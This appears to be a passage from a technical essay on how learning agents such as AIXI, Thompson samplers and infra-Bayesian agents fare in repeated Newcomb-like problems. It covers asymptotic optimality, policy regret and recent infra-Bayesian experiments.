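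A correlation with each separate choice is harder to lose, but self-knowledge can still wear it away. The following illustration uses invented numbers and considers only the next payout. The agent has one-boxed in every round so far, and its mixture contains two universes with equal prior weights:

- **Foreseen lapses:** The agent two-boxes in 1% of rounds, and the predictor forecasts every choice with 99% accuracy.
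- **Unforeseen slips:** The agent two-boxes in 0.01% of rounds, and the box is full with probability 0.99 whatever it does.

Both universes predict the same payouts after one-boxing. But each time the agent one-boxes, the universe of foreseen lapses becomes slightly less probable, because it assigns a higher probability to two-boxing. Let s be the probability that the agent is in that universe, given that it two-boxes in the next round. The expected gain from one-boxing over two-boxing is $980,000s − $1,000.

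| Rounds of one-boxing so far | s | Expected gain from one-boxing again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | about +$969,000 |
| 500 | 0.41 | about +$399,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0047 | about +$3,700 |
| 1,155 | 0.00102 | about −$1 |

After 1,155 rounds, the agent takes both boxes because it has become convinced that it almost never does so and that any such lapse would be unforeseen. If the predictor is in fact act-matching, the box is empty with probability 0.99. An empty box raises the agent's odds on foreseen lapses by a factor of 9,900, and the agent goes back to one-boxing. It relapses about once every 925 rounds and earns about $988,900 per round, slightly less than the $990,000 it would earn by never relapsing.

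AIXI wouldn't go back to two-boxing if it started with equal weights on the two corresponding environments, "matching" and "nearly always full". Its own actions don't change the relative weight of these environments, and neither do the payouts as long as it keeps one-boxing.

The joint agent wouldn't relapse either if its mixture also contained a universe in which foreseen lapses are as rare as the slips. Constant one-boxing would never shift the odds between that universe and the one with unforeseen slips. The added universe could therefore sustain one-boxing if its program were at most nine bits longer than the other's. Near-certainty about its own choice is thus not enough to make an agent two-box. Its choice depends on how it divides the small remaining probability between departures that the predictor would foresee and departures that the predictor would miss.

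In the limit, even that small probability disappears. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* then defines the agent's expectation for an action it never takes as the limit of a series of models that still allow the action. Which action looks better can depend on the series chosen, even if both series have the same limit for everything that actually happens. In one series, the agent one-boxes and finds a full box with probability 1 − ε, and two-boxes and finds an empty box with probability ε. However small ε becomes, two-boxing still means an empty box, so one-boxing stays optimal. In another series, the box is also full in the rare case that the agent two-boxes, so two-boxing looks better by $1,000.

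The paper proves that any set of deterministic policies can form a subjective embedded equilibrium in an environment where agents also have to learn their rewards, given suitable beliefs about actions that nobody takes. Constant one-boxing and constant two-boxing therefore both qualify, whatever kind of predictor the agent faces. The same holds for ordinary Bayesian agents. The convergence theorem guarantees that a joint agent ends up with accurate beliefs about its own path, but gives no reason to expect that path to be the profitable one.

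### When the agent can't exploit the correlation

Nozick's inheritance case raised the standard objection to evidential reasoning, that it treats a sign of good fortune as a way of getting it. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the objection numerically with a simpler version of the parasite problem. Half of all agents carry the parasite, which lowers their utility by 10. Petting a kitten raises utility by 1. Carriers pet it with probability 0.8 and healthy agents with probability 0.2, but petting doesn't cause infection.

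| Action | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Pet the kitten | −7 | −4 |
| Don't pet it | −2 | −5 |

The evidential agent leaves the kitten alone but gains nothing by doing so. Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by whether an agent that follows it wins. Evidential theory fails that test here and causal theory fails it in Newcomb's problem, so they conclude that neither is the final answer.

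One possible reply is that the stated probabilities don't describe an evidential agent. If the agent always calculates that it shouldn't pet the kitten, it refuses whether or not it is infected, so its refusal isn't evidence that it is healthy. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a similar mismatch between their agents, which follow fixed policies, and their models, which must give every action a positive probability.

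This reply is persuasive about the parasite, but it could also undermine the case for one-boxing. An agent that always one-boxes does so even in the 1% of rounds when the box is empty, so its one-boxing isn't evidence of a full box either. The two problems differ when the agent departs from its habit. An act-matching predictor foresees the departure, while the parasite has no connection with a choice the agent makes by calculation or coin toss.

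A learner can discover this difference if it faces the problem many times. Suppose each round carries a new risk of infection, and the agent finds out afterwards whether it was infected. Under the original model, an agent that always refuses to pet the kitten should be infected in only 20% of rounds, but it is infected in about half of them. Each round gives an average of 0.32 bits of evidence against the model, so 31 rounds give about ten bits.

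The agent may still suspect that petting would signal an even higher risk, and it will keep refusing if it thinks the difference is more than ten percentage points. To find out, it has to pet some kittens. If it flips a coin to choose, it will be infected about half the time after either choice, and it can start petting without worry. With a predictor that matched its acts, the agent would still find the correlation when choosing by coin flip.

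## What do guarantees of asymptotic optimality promise here?

Some learning agents are provably asymptotically optimal, which means that in every environment of a given class, their expected future reward approaches the best attainable from the history they have reached. If the class includes the game with an act-matching predictor, such an agent ends up one-boxing. But against a policy-based predictor, an agent can be asymptotically optimal and still collect only $1,000 a round forever.

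### Three versions of the property

Let $V^\pi_\mu(h)$ be the expected discounted future reward of policy π after history h in environment μ, and let $V^*_\mu(h)$ be the highest value that any policy could achieve from there. The agent's shortfall in round t is

$$\delta_t=V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$$

A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class M if the shortfall vanishes in every environment μ in M. There are three main versions:

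$$\text{Strong:}\quad \delta_t\to 0\ \text{ with probability 1}$$

$$\text{In mean:}\quad \mathbb{E}[\delta_t]\to 0$$

$$\text{Weak:}\quad \frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\delta_k\to 0\ \text{ with probability 1}$$

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) introduced the strong and weak versions of asymptotic optimality in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. The values are normalised by the remaining discount weight. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) explains that without this normalisation, all values would converge to zero and the results would be trivial.

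The table below shows how the versions differ when an agent with a fixed discount factor faces an act-matching predictor that is 99% accurate. The agent one-boxes except where noted.

| When the agent still two-boxes | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never, after some round | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In runs of ten rounds, with a run starting in round t with probability 1/t | No | Yes | Yes |
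| In rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on | No | No | Yes |
| In a random 5% of rounds | No | No | No |

The weak and in-mean versions both allow infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as they become rare enough. Strong optimality implies both, but according to Leike, neither implies the other.

### Which agents have it

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. His theorem covers every Bayes-optimal agent whose class contains all computable environments, whatever its prior.

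Leike's presentation of the proof uses an environment where a familiar action pays 1/2 every round and another action starts a long detour without reward. The detours lengthen over time, so one that starts in round t leaves the agent with a value of at most 1/t. A Bayesian agent's estimate of the future reward from its own policy converges to the truth, so if the agent took infinitely many detours, its estimates at the start of them would approach zero. But the environment is deterministic, so the agent's posterior weight on it never falls below the prior weight w. Always taking the familiar action is worth 1/2 in this environment, so the estimate stays at w/2 or above. The agent must therefore stop taking detours at some point. In a second environment that behaves identically up to that point and then changes, the agent's shortfall stays at 1/2 forever.

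A predictor could exploit an agent in the same way. It could leave every box empty until the agent gives up on one-boxing, then match the agent's acts from then on. The agent would keep two-boxing and receiving $1,000, with no sign that anything had changed. But Orseau's theorem shows only that every such agent fails in some environment. Whether AIXI fails against an ordinary act-matching predictor depends on the prior.

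Bayesian agents do better with a smaller class of environments. Hutter showed that a Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of ergodic finite-state Markov decision processes if its effective horizon, the number of future rounds it cares about, keeps growing. In an ergodic process, the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does, so no mistake is permanent. The game with an act-matching predictor belongs to this class because it has only one state. An agent that considered only such environments and had a growing horizon would therefore learn to one-box. The result fails with a bounded horizon, because a prior similar to the dogmatic ones can still lock the agent into a suboptimal policy.

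Lattimore and Hutter studied the class of all deterministic computable environments and proved three negative results about deterministic policies:

- No policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, if the discount function is computable.
- No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.
- If round k has discount weight 1/(k(k + 1)), no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, computable or not.

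The first proof starts with an environment where "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, these are runs of about 29 rounds, which contain a quarter of the discount weight. In a second environment, every "down" after a run of that length would give a reward of 1. The agent never makes such a run, so its shortfall is always at least 1/4.

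The second proof uses an adversarial predictor. If the agent's policy is computable, an environment can run the same program to predict the agent's action and give a reward of 1 only when the agent acts differently from the prediction. The agent then receives no reward, although another policy would receive 1 every round.

In the third result, the agent becomes too patient. In round t, half of the remaining discount weight lies more than t rounds ahead, so the agent would have to explore for a constant fraction of its life to rule out rewards that take t rounds to unlock.

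With a fixed discount factor, Lattimore and Hutter found a weakly optimal policy. It acts optimally for the first environment on a list that fits the whole history. In round t, it also has a 1/t probability of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log t rounds. With natural logarithms, that comes to about 14 bursts and roughly 100 random actions in the first million rounds. The policy is incomputable because no program can reliably find the first environment that fits.

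Those results cover only deterministic environments, so they apply to a perfect act-matching predictor but not to one with 99% accuracy. Two other agents can handle random environments. BayesExp, which Lattimore proposed in 2013, adds phases of exploration to a Bayesian agent. Thompson sampling repeatedly draws an environment from the posterior and acts as if it were the true one.

| Agent | Class of environments | Condition on discounting | Result |
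|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI and other Bayes-optimal agents | All computable environments | None that helps | Not asymptotically optimal |
| Bayes-optimal agents | Ergodic finite-state processes | Horizon grows | Strong |
| Lattimore and Hutter's explorer | Deterministic computable environments | Fixed discount factor | Weak |
| BayesExp | Any countable class | Horizon grows, but more slowly than time | Weak |
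| Thompson sampling | Any countable class | None | In mean |

Leike gives an intuition for the Thompson sampling result. If the agent acts on an environment in the class that is too optimistic, it earns less than that environment predicted, which is evidence against it. Acting on one that is too pessimistic may produce no evidence. The agent discovers its mistake only when it draws a better environment and earns more than the pessimistic one predicted. "Always empty" is a pessimistic hypothesis, and the agent refutes it by drawing the matching hypothesis.

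### What follows against an act-matching predictor

On the scale from 0 to 1, one-boxing against a 99% accurate act-matching predictor earns about 0.978 more per round than two-boxing, whatever happened before. With a fixed discount factor γ, the shortfall therefore satisfies

$$\delta_t\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\times 0.978\times P(\text{two-boxing in round }t\mid h_{<t})$$

If the shortfall approaches zero, so does the probability of two-boxing. A strongly optimal agent that doesn't randomise will two-box only finitely many times. If an agent is optimal in mean, its chance of two-boxing in round t approaches zero as t grows. If it is weakly optimal, the share of rounds in which it two-boxes approaches zero. In all three cases, the agent's average payout approaches $990,000.

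None of these results limits how long this can take. Leike notes that in general environments, the number of rounds needed cannot be guaranteed to be polynomial in 1/ε and 1/p, where ε is the tolerated shortfall and p is the tolerated probability of exceeding it. The Thompson sampler in the earlier example needed about 480 million rounds on average to try one-boxing.

### The yardstick holds the environment fixed

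The definition compares π with other policies in the same environment μ. If the predictor goes by the agent's policy, the environment itself depends on π. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the environment that the agent faces when it follows π. The shortfall is then

$$\delta_t=\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}_{\mu_\pi}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu_\pi}(h_{<t})$$

The alternative policy π′ has to play against boxes that the predictor filled for π. If π always two-boxes, the large box in $\mu_\pi$ is empty in every round, so no policy can earn more than $1,000 a round there, and the two-boxer's shortfall is zero.

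We can work out what asymptotic optimality guarantees under Hoang's rule, where the probability that the box is full equals the probability that the agent one-boxes. The policies below do not depend on the past.

| Probability of one-boxing | Earned per round | Best possible with the same boxes | Shortfall per round | Loss compared with the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $999,000 |
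| 0.5 | $500,500 | $501,000 | $500 | $499,500 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

The last two columns rank the policies in opposite orders. By the standard of asymptotic optimality, the constant two-boxer has no shortfall, while the constant one-boxer falls short by $1,000 in every round. In the transparent game with a 1% error rate, the constant two-boxer again has no shortfall, although it earns $11,000 a round and another policy would earn $990,010.

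An agent that one-boxes because it wrongly believes in a matching program has the same permanent shortfall of $1,000. If its present act had no effect on its later choices, a guarantee covering $\mu_\pi$ would force it to switch to two-boxing. But a learner's present act usually affects its later choices, and so later forecasts. If the agent is patient enough, the policy of one-boxing until a first lapse and two-boxing ever after has no shortfall either, and it earns a million dollars a round. The guarantee is compatible with both outcomes and gives no reason to expect the better one.

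### Lost prizes, missing hypotheses and impatience

Even in an ordinary environment, the guarantee covers only future performance. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* describes a strongly optimal agent as one that will eventually perform optimally "from its position". Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent would count as optimal even if it deliberately entered a "hell" it couldn't escape, since every policy is equally good there.

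Something similar can happen with the earlier predictor that checks the last 100 choices. After a single lapse, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 two-boxes forever. This is its best continuation, so its shortfall is zero, even though it earns $999,000 less per round than if it had never lapsed.

Regret measures such losses. Leike defines it as the best policy's total expected reward over the first m rounds, minus the agent's, without discounting. No agent can keep regret low in every environment. For example, in one environment action α leads to reward 0 forever and β to reward 1 forever, and in another the two actions are swapped. Whichever action the agent takes first, it gets reward 0 forever in one of the two environments.

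Leike proves that regret grows more slowly than time if the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, the environment lets it recover from mistakes with a loss that shrinks over time, and the discounting meets two requirements. The discount weights must fall steadily without reaching zero, and the horizon must grow more slowly than time. The weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ meet both requirements. Because their horizon grows without limit, a predictor that checks 100 past choices also meets the recovery condition. A Thompson sampler with these weights would therefore earn an average approaching a million a round against that predictor.

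All of these positive results also require the true environment to be in the agent's model class. An environment whose predictor uses a computable act-matching or history-based rule is in AIXI's class, but one whose predictor copies an incomputable agent may not be. Reflective oracles can bring it into the class, but the standard of optimality is still flawed because it holds the predictor's copy of the agent fixed.

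The order of limits also matters. Asymptotic optimality keeps the discount function fixed and lets the number of rounds grow, so an impatient agent stays impatient even after it has learned everything relevant. Letting the discount factor approach 1 changes what counts as optimal. The next table shows this for a predictor that checks the last 1,000 choices and an agent that knows this rule and starts with an empty record.

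| Discount factor | Value of the best policy, as a constant payment per round | What the best policy does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $1,000 | Always two-boxes |
| 0.999 | about $368,000 | Builds the record |
| 0.9999 | about $905,000 | Builds the record |
| 0.99999 | about $990,000 | Builds the record |

At a discount factor of 0.99, no amount of experience would lead an optimal agent to one-box. In an online discussion of learning and decision theory, one researcher said she was always interested in the limit where the discount factor goes to 1, because an agent that starts out ignorant needs time to learn. In this limit, the loss from a single failed trial becomes small, but the loss from a trial with permanent consequences does not. The limit also makes no difference for an agent that always two-boxes under Hoang's rule, because that agent's shortfall is zero at every discount factor.

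### Policy regret

Researchers in online learning study algorithms that choose repeatedly while an "adversary" sets the rewards. An oblivious adversary ignores the player's actions, as the weather does, and an adaptive one responds to them. Let $f_t(a_1,\ldots,a_t)$ be the reward in round t after those actions. Standard regret compares the player with the best single action a while leaving the player's past as it was:

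$$\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1},a)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1,\ldots,a_t)$$

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) argues that this measure loses much of its meaning when the adversary adapts. An algorithm can reduce its standard regret without choosing good actions, by "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". The paper proposes policy regret, which asks what would have happened if the player had taken action a all along:

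$$\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a,\ldots,a)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1,\ldots,a_t)$$

As an illustration, take 100 rounds against the last-choice predictor, starting with an empty box.

| Player | Total earned | Standard regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always two-boxes | $100,000 | $0 | $98,900,000 |
| Always one-boxes | $99,000,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

A player who minimised standard regret would learn to two-box, because at each point in the actual history, two-boxing would have paid $1,000 more.

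Low policy regret is harder to guarantee than low standard regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) cites an earlier proof that, for every learning algorithm, some adaptive adversary makes policy regret grow in proportion to time, even when standard regret may grow more slowly. An adversary could do this by permanently lowering rewards after a particular first action. Low policy regret is easier to guarantee against an adversary with bounded memory m, which *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (2018) defines as one whose rewards depend only on the m + 1 most recent actions. The predictor that checks the last 100 choices has a memory of 100.

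For such adversaries, *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* gives a simple method. The player repeats each choice for a block of rounds longer than the adversary's memory, and an ordinary algorithm treats the block as a single round. If the ordinary algorithm's regret grows like $T^q$, the method's policy regret grows like $T^{1/(2-q)}$. For a bandit with a fixed number of arms, policy regret grows like $T^{2/3}$, so policy regret per round falls like $T^{-1/3}$. The same idea let FoE learn to cooperate with three-tit for tat.

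In these papers the adversary responds to past actions, not to the policy behind them. The definition extends naturally to a policy-based predictor:

$$\sup_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu_{\pi'}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu_\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

Each policy now faces the boxes that the predictor would have filled for it. Under Hoang's rule, constant two-boxing has a regret of $999,000 a round and constant one-boxing has none. This extension is an illustration, not a definition from the papers.

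A learner could try to reduce this regret by testing whole policies in blocks. In the transparent game with a 1% error rate, blocks of always two-boxing would average $11,000, and blocks of one-boxing at a full box would average $990,010. As long as the predictor goes by the policy of the current block, this comparison shows that one-boxing at a full box earns more, which separate averages for each action would not show. A developer of infra-Bayesianism has dismissed this approach as blind trial and error because it makes no use of regularities in the world.

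### Infra-Bayesian learning

Infra-Bayesianism tries to provide a better guarantee by changing what a hypothesis is. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed it with Alex Appel, explained the idea on the podcast AXRP. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might see. If none of the hypotheses is true, Bayesian reasoning generally has no guarantee. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, which can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is zero" contains all distributions with that feature, including ones in which the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern.

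The agent has prior weights $w_i$ on such sets $\Psi_i$ and judges a policy by its worst case within each set:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\min_{\mu\in\Psi_i}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[u]$$

For Newcomb's problem, the agent considers a hypothesis in which the predictor may forecast anything, but a false forecast leads to infinite utility. The evidence never contradicts this hypothesis if the predictor is always right. With an opaque box, the values are as follows:

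| Agent's choice | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A false forecast is assigned infinite utility, so it can't be the worst case. The agent therefore plans as if the forecast will be correct, and one-boxes. It doesn't need an exact model of a predictor that is modelling it. In a later version, Kosoy and Appel replaced infinite utility with an empty set of possible outcomes. The minimum over an empty set is infinite, so the calculation gives the same result.

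Kosoy claims that in repeated games of this kind, the agent always converges to the payoff of the policy that is best in advance, given correct predictions. The claim has two main conditions. The agent's prior must include the relevant hypothesis, and the game must be pseudocausal, meaning that nothing depends on what the agent would do in a situation with zero probability. Guarantees for learners also usually require that the agent can't do irreversible harm to itself, and Kosoy accepts that limit.

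The error-free transparent game shows why the second condition matters. Suppose the agent plans to one-box if it sees a full box. In the worst case, the predictor wrongly expects two-boxing and leaves the box empty. The agent then gets $1,000 and never sees a full box, so nothing tests the forecast. Two-boxing has the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer one-boxing.

A little noise removes the tie. If the box is full 1% of the time whatever the forecast, a false forecast is sometimes tested and fails, so it can no longer be the worst case. Planning to one-box when the box is full is then worth $1,000,000, while planning to two-box is worth $11,000. Kosoy also considered adding random errors to the agent's own actions, but found that solution somewhat hacky.

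### The 2026 implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes. The agent stores a finite set of triples (λ, μ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is a constant. Each triple assigns a return function f the value

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b$$

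and the agent uses the lowest of these values. After an observation, the update adds to b what the policy would have earned in the branches that didn't occur. An ordinary Bayesian update discards those branches. Keeping them lets the agent continue to favour the plan it preferred before the observation.

In the first test, the agent had a single triple and faced four two-armed bandits. Its choices and regret were identical to those of an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

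In the second test, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism set each arm's chance of a reward in every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would have done so even if the first arm had kept yielding more reward. Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would have made the same choice.

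Only the third test involved learning under this kind of uncertainty. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with a prior probability for it.

| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Bayesian prior for a risky world | Median total regret | Catastrophe rate |
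|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesians with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to about 100 times the regret of the Bayesian with the correct prior. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret in those worlds equaled the loss from choosing the worse arm 99 times.

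These experiments don't test the claim about Newcomb-like games. The agent in the Newcomb experiment had nothing to learn, and Aryal and colleagues leave planning over several steps for future work. They also report that their regret bounds grow in proportion to time, whereas the regret of an agent that learned to play optimally would grow more slowly.

### Does the method assume its answer?

A critic in an online discussion objected that the infinite utility is artificial. The modeller assigns it to the cases where the predictor is wrong, and the worst-case rule then ignores those cases. Crossing them out by hand would have the same effect, so on this view the framework only returns what the modeller put in. The critic saw the failure in the error-free transparent game as evidence of this.

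A developer of the framework replied that the later version doesn't need infinite utility. She mainly argued that causal and evidential decision theory assume an agent that already knows how its world works, in the form each theory requires. She thought it better to test whether an agent that must learn the game ends up with the optimal reward, and claimed that infra-Bayesian agents provably do in pseudocausal games.

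The critic is right that the agent one-boxes because of the ban on false forecasts. Without the ban, the box is empty in the worst case whichever choice the agent makes, so it would two-box for the certain $1,000. The later version expresses the ban differently without changing its effect. But any learner needs a suitable hypothesis in its prior. AIXI needs a program that gives the right payout probabilities, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent needs only a set that contains the true environment and has a good enough worst case. This weaker requirement allows for predictors too complex for the agent to model, but it doesn't ensure that the agent's prior contains such a set, or that the agent can find the best policy with a realistic amount of computation.

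The restriction to pseudocausal games is easier to defend. Any theory of rational choice must limit the problems it has to solve, because someone can always design an environment that penalises a particular kind of agent. This restriction excludes only games in which the predictor has zero chance of showing a full box by mistake.
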